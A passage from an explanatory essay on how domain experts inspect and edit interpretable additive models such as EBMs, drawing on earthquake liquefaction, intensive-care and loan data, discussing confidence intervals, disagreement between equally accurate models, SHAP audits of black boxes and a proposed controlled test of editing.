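One site near a river shook strongly, but its ground stayed in place. The original model predicted this correctly because it treated strong shaking near a river as a sign of safety, while the edited model got it wrong. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that the soil at such sites resists sliding, but the data don't cover soil. If so, the original pattern works in Christchurch but might fail in a city with different soil. The test could measure only the harm from the edits, because any benefit would show up in another earthquake.

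Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) measured both in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*. They used an early version of the Boston database to predict deaths in intensive care with 126 rules, such as "over 75, with low blood pressure and a low coma score". Fifteen clinicians judged the risk of death for patients matching each rule, without seeing the actual death rates. The researchers then removed the rules where the clinicians' judgments differed most from the data, and retrained the model.

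Removing rules lowered the AUC on patients from the original data. Removing the most disputed rules raised it on a later version of the database, which recorded many of the same patients' values differently, and on new patients from the following four years. But when the researchers kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance fell on the changed data too. Part of the gain may have come from the model being smaller, since the researchers only removed rules.

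The disputed rules also led them to two faults in the data:

- The database gave the lowest possible coma score to patients on breathing tubes, who can't respond to questions. Only 19% of these patients died, compared with 28% of other patients with low scores.
- A measure of oxygen in the blood was missing for 54% of patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Most of these patients were not on breathing tubes, so the measure partly told the model who was on one.

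Both patterns can disappear when a hospital changes how it keeps records. A developer would not discover this risk with an ordinary validation set, because it contains the same patterns. Gennatas and colleagues point out that, given enough data, a developer who tuned on such a set would end up ignoring the clinicians altogether.

The study is the best evidence here that expert knowledge can improve robustness, but its model was not additive, because each rule combined three to five features. The benefit came from rules that people could judge one at a time.

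### Where the data run out

Editors need to know which parts of a curve are based on few cases. A confidence interval shows roughly how much the curve might change if someone collected a new sample and fitted the model again. Suppose each point on a curve is the average of nearby outcomes, whose standard deviation is σ. The 95% interval is then about ±0.04σ where the average covers 2,500 loans and ±0.39σ where it covers 25.

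An EBM usually estimates this uncertainty from how much its bagged versions differ. Caruana and colleagues used 100 versions for the pneumonia model. The error bars were wide from about age 90 upwards and consistent with a constant risk, so the researchers suspected that the drop in risk after age 100 was not real. The bars were fairly narrow around age 67, where the risk jumped. To explain the jump, the researchers speculated that retirement might affect how quickly people got care.

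Fang and colleagues derive intervals without repeated fits. They change the boosting algorithm so that it averages trees instead of adding them up. After many rounds, each point on a curve is then close to a weighted sum of the training outcomes, and its standard error is

σ · √(sum of the squared weights)

The interval is narrower where there are more similar cases, because each case gets a smaller weight. Once the model is fitted, the time needed to compute an interval depends on the number of features and bins, not on the number of cases.

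The theory assumes that the true function is additive and that no combination of feature values within the data's range is extremely rare. The second assumption rules out gaps in the data, where a warning would be most useful. The intervals also reflect only variation across new samples from the same population, so they can't reveal a concept shift. With enough asthmatic patients, the interval around the misleading asthma effect would be very narrow.

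Someone reading the model may take a pattern as real even when it comes from a small sample. The ground slid at two of the 21 Christchurch sites with very shallow groundwater. If these sites were independent, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 30%, well below the 42% for all sites. But neighbouring sites probably have similar soil, so they provide less evidence than 21 independent sites would.

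### When the curves mislead the editor

An editor sees the curves of only one model, and another equally accurate model may have quite different curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several additive models on ten datasets. Four of the models, including an EBM and a spline model, had average AUCs within 0.2 percentage points of one another. On records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, race had a strong effect on the predicted risk of reoffending in a spline model. In a variant of the EBM that always picked the most useful feature next, race had almost no effect. That model could still include the effect through features correlated with race, and an editor who checked only the curve for race would miss it.

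The algorithm also determines which faults an editor can see. In the same Boston intensive-care data, Chang and colleagues' EBM showed a sharp dip at the filled-in oxygen value of 332, while the spline model smoothed over the dip and distorted the curve around it. This favours EBMs for finding faults. But in simulations where the true curve was smooth, the tree-based models still produced abrupt jumps, so an editor might look for a medical explanation for a jump the algorithm had created.

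Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models instead of one. That would reveal which curves are uncertain but also multiply the work. Caruana and colleagues built another GA2M, for hospital readmissions, with 4,456 terms. Reading them all would take 223 hours at the Münster team's pace of three minutes each. Pairs are also harder to judge than single curves, and the Münster doctors couldn't interpret any of their five pairs.

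Experts can misjudge even curves that they understand. The clinicians in the study by Gennatas and colleagues overestimated the risk of being over 80 and underestimated the danger of two abnormal blood values. Mitchell, Ver Hoef and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning*, used an EBM to find the tops of violent storms in satellite images. They first attributed an odd spike in one curve to shadows, but later found that it came from low clouds and dark ground, and flattened it. Another function, a pairwise one, also looked wrong but turned out to help the model find storm tops in shadow, so deleting it would have been a mistake.

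Mitchell and colleagues also found that too much fine-tuning by hand made the model worse. They advise against major changes based on a single image and recommend using the validation data only after a first round of edits. Otherwise the person editing the model can overfit, as an algorithm can.

Wang and colleagues interviewed data scientists, who disagreed about a loan model's curve showing that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little more. Five of them found this plausible, since people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five changed the curve anyway, one to make it monotonic and the other because they thought people shouldn't be punished for having no debt.

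### Auditing a black box

People can also find and fix some faults in black-box models. Hsiao and colleagues used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, on a random forest and XGBoost. In both, strong shaking often appeared to lower the predicted chance of sliding, as it did in the EBM. XGBoost accepts monotonicity constraints, so a developer could have retrained it so that stronger shaking never lowered that prediction.

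Fixing a black box is harder when the fault is more specific. SHAP only estimates what each feature contributes, and the model has no separate curve for each feature that someone could edit. Retraining with a constraint can also change the rest of the model. But Ferrere and colleagues found that single-feature and pairwise effects often reproduce most of a black box's predictions, so the gap between the two kinds of model may be modest for tabular data. The rules that Gennatas and colleagues showed to clinicians also came from boosted trees.

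### What a controlled test would compare

To isolate the effect of editing, researchers could train one EBM at one hospital, make several versions of it and test them all at other hospitals. They would also need black-box models that had received the same attention.

| Version | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| EBM without edits | How well the model transfers by itself |
| EBM edited by doctors | The total effect of editing |
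| EBM with random edits of similar number and size | Whether medical knowledge matters, or only simplification |
| EBM with monotonicity constraints only | Whether anyone needs to inspect the curves |
| XGBoost with the same constraints | Whether the model needs to be additive |
| XGBoost audited by doctors for the same number of hours, then retrained | Whether readable curves make faults easier to fix |

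The doctors would have to finish their edits before seeing any data from the new hospitals. Several teams should edit separate copies, since one team's success might be luck. The new hospitals should include some that treat patients or keep records differently, because editing ought to help most there.

Overall accuracy would be a poor measure of success. The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 of 5,000 people, so even correcting a wrong prediction for every one of them would have raised accuracy by only 0.56 percentage points. The researchers would also need to report results for the patients whose predictions changed, and include enough such patients to tell a real improvement from chance.
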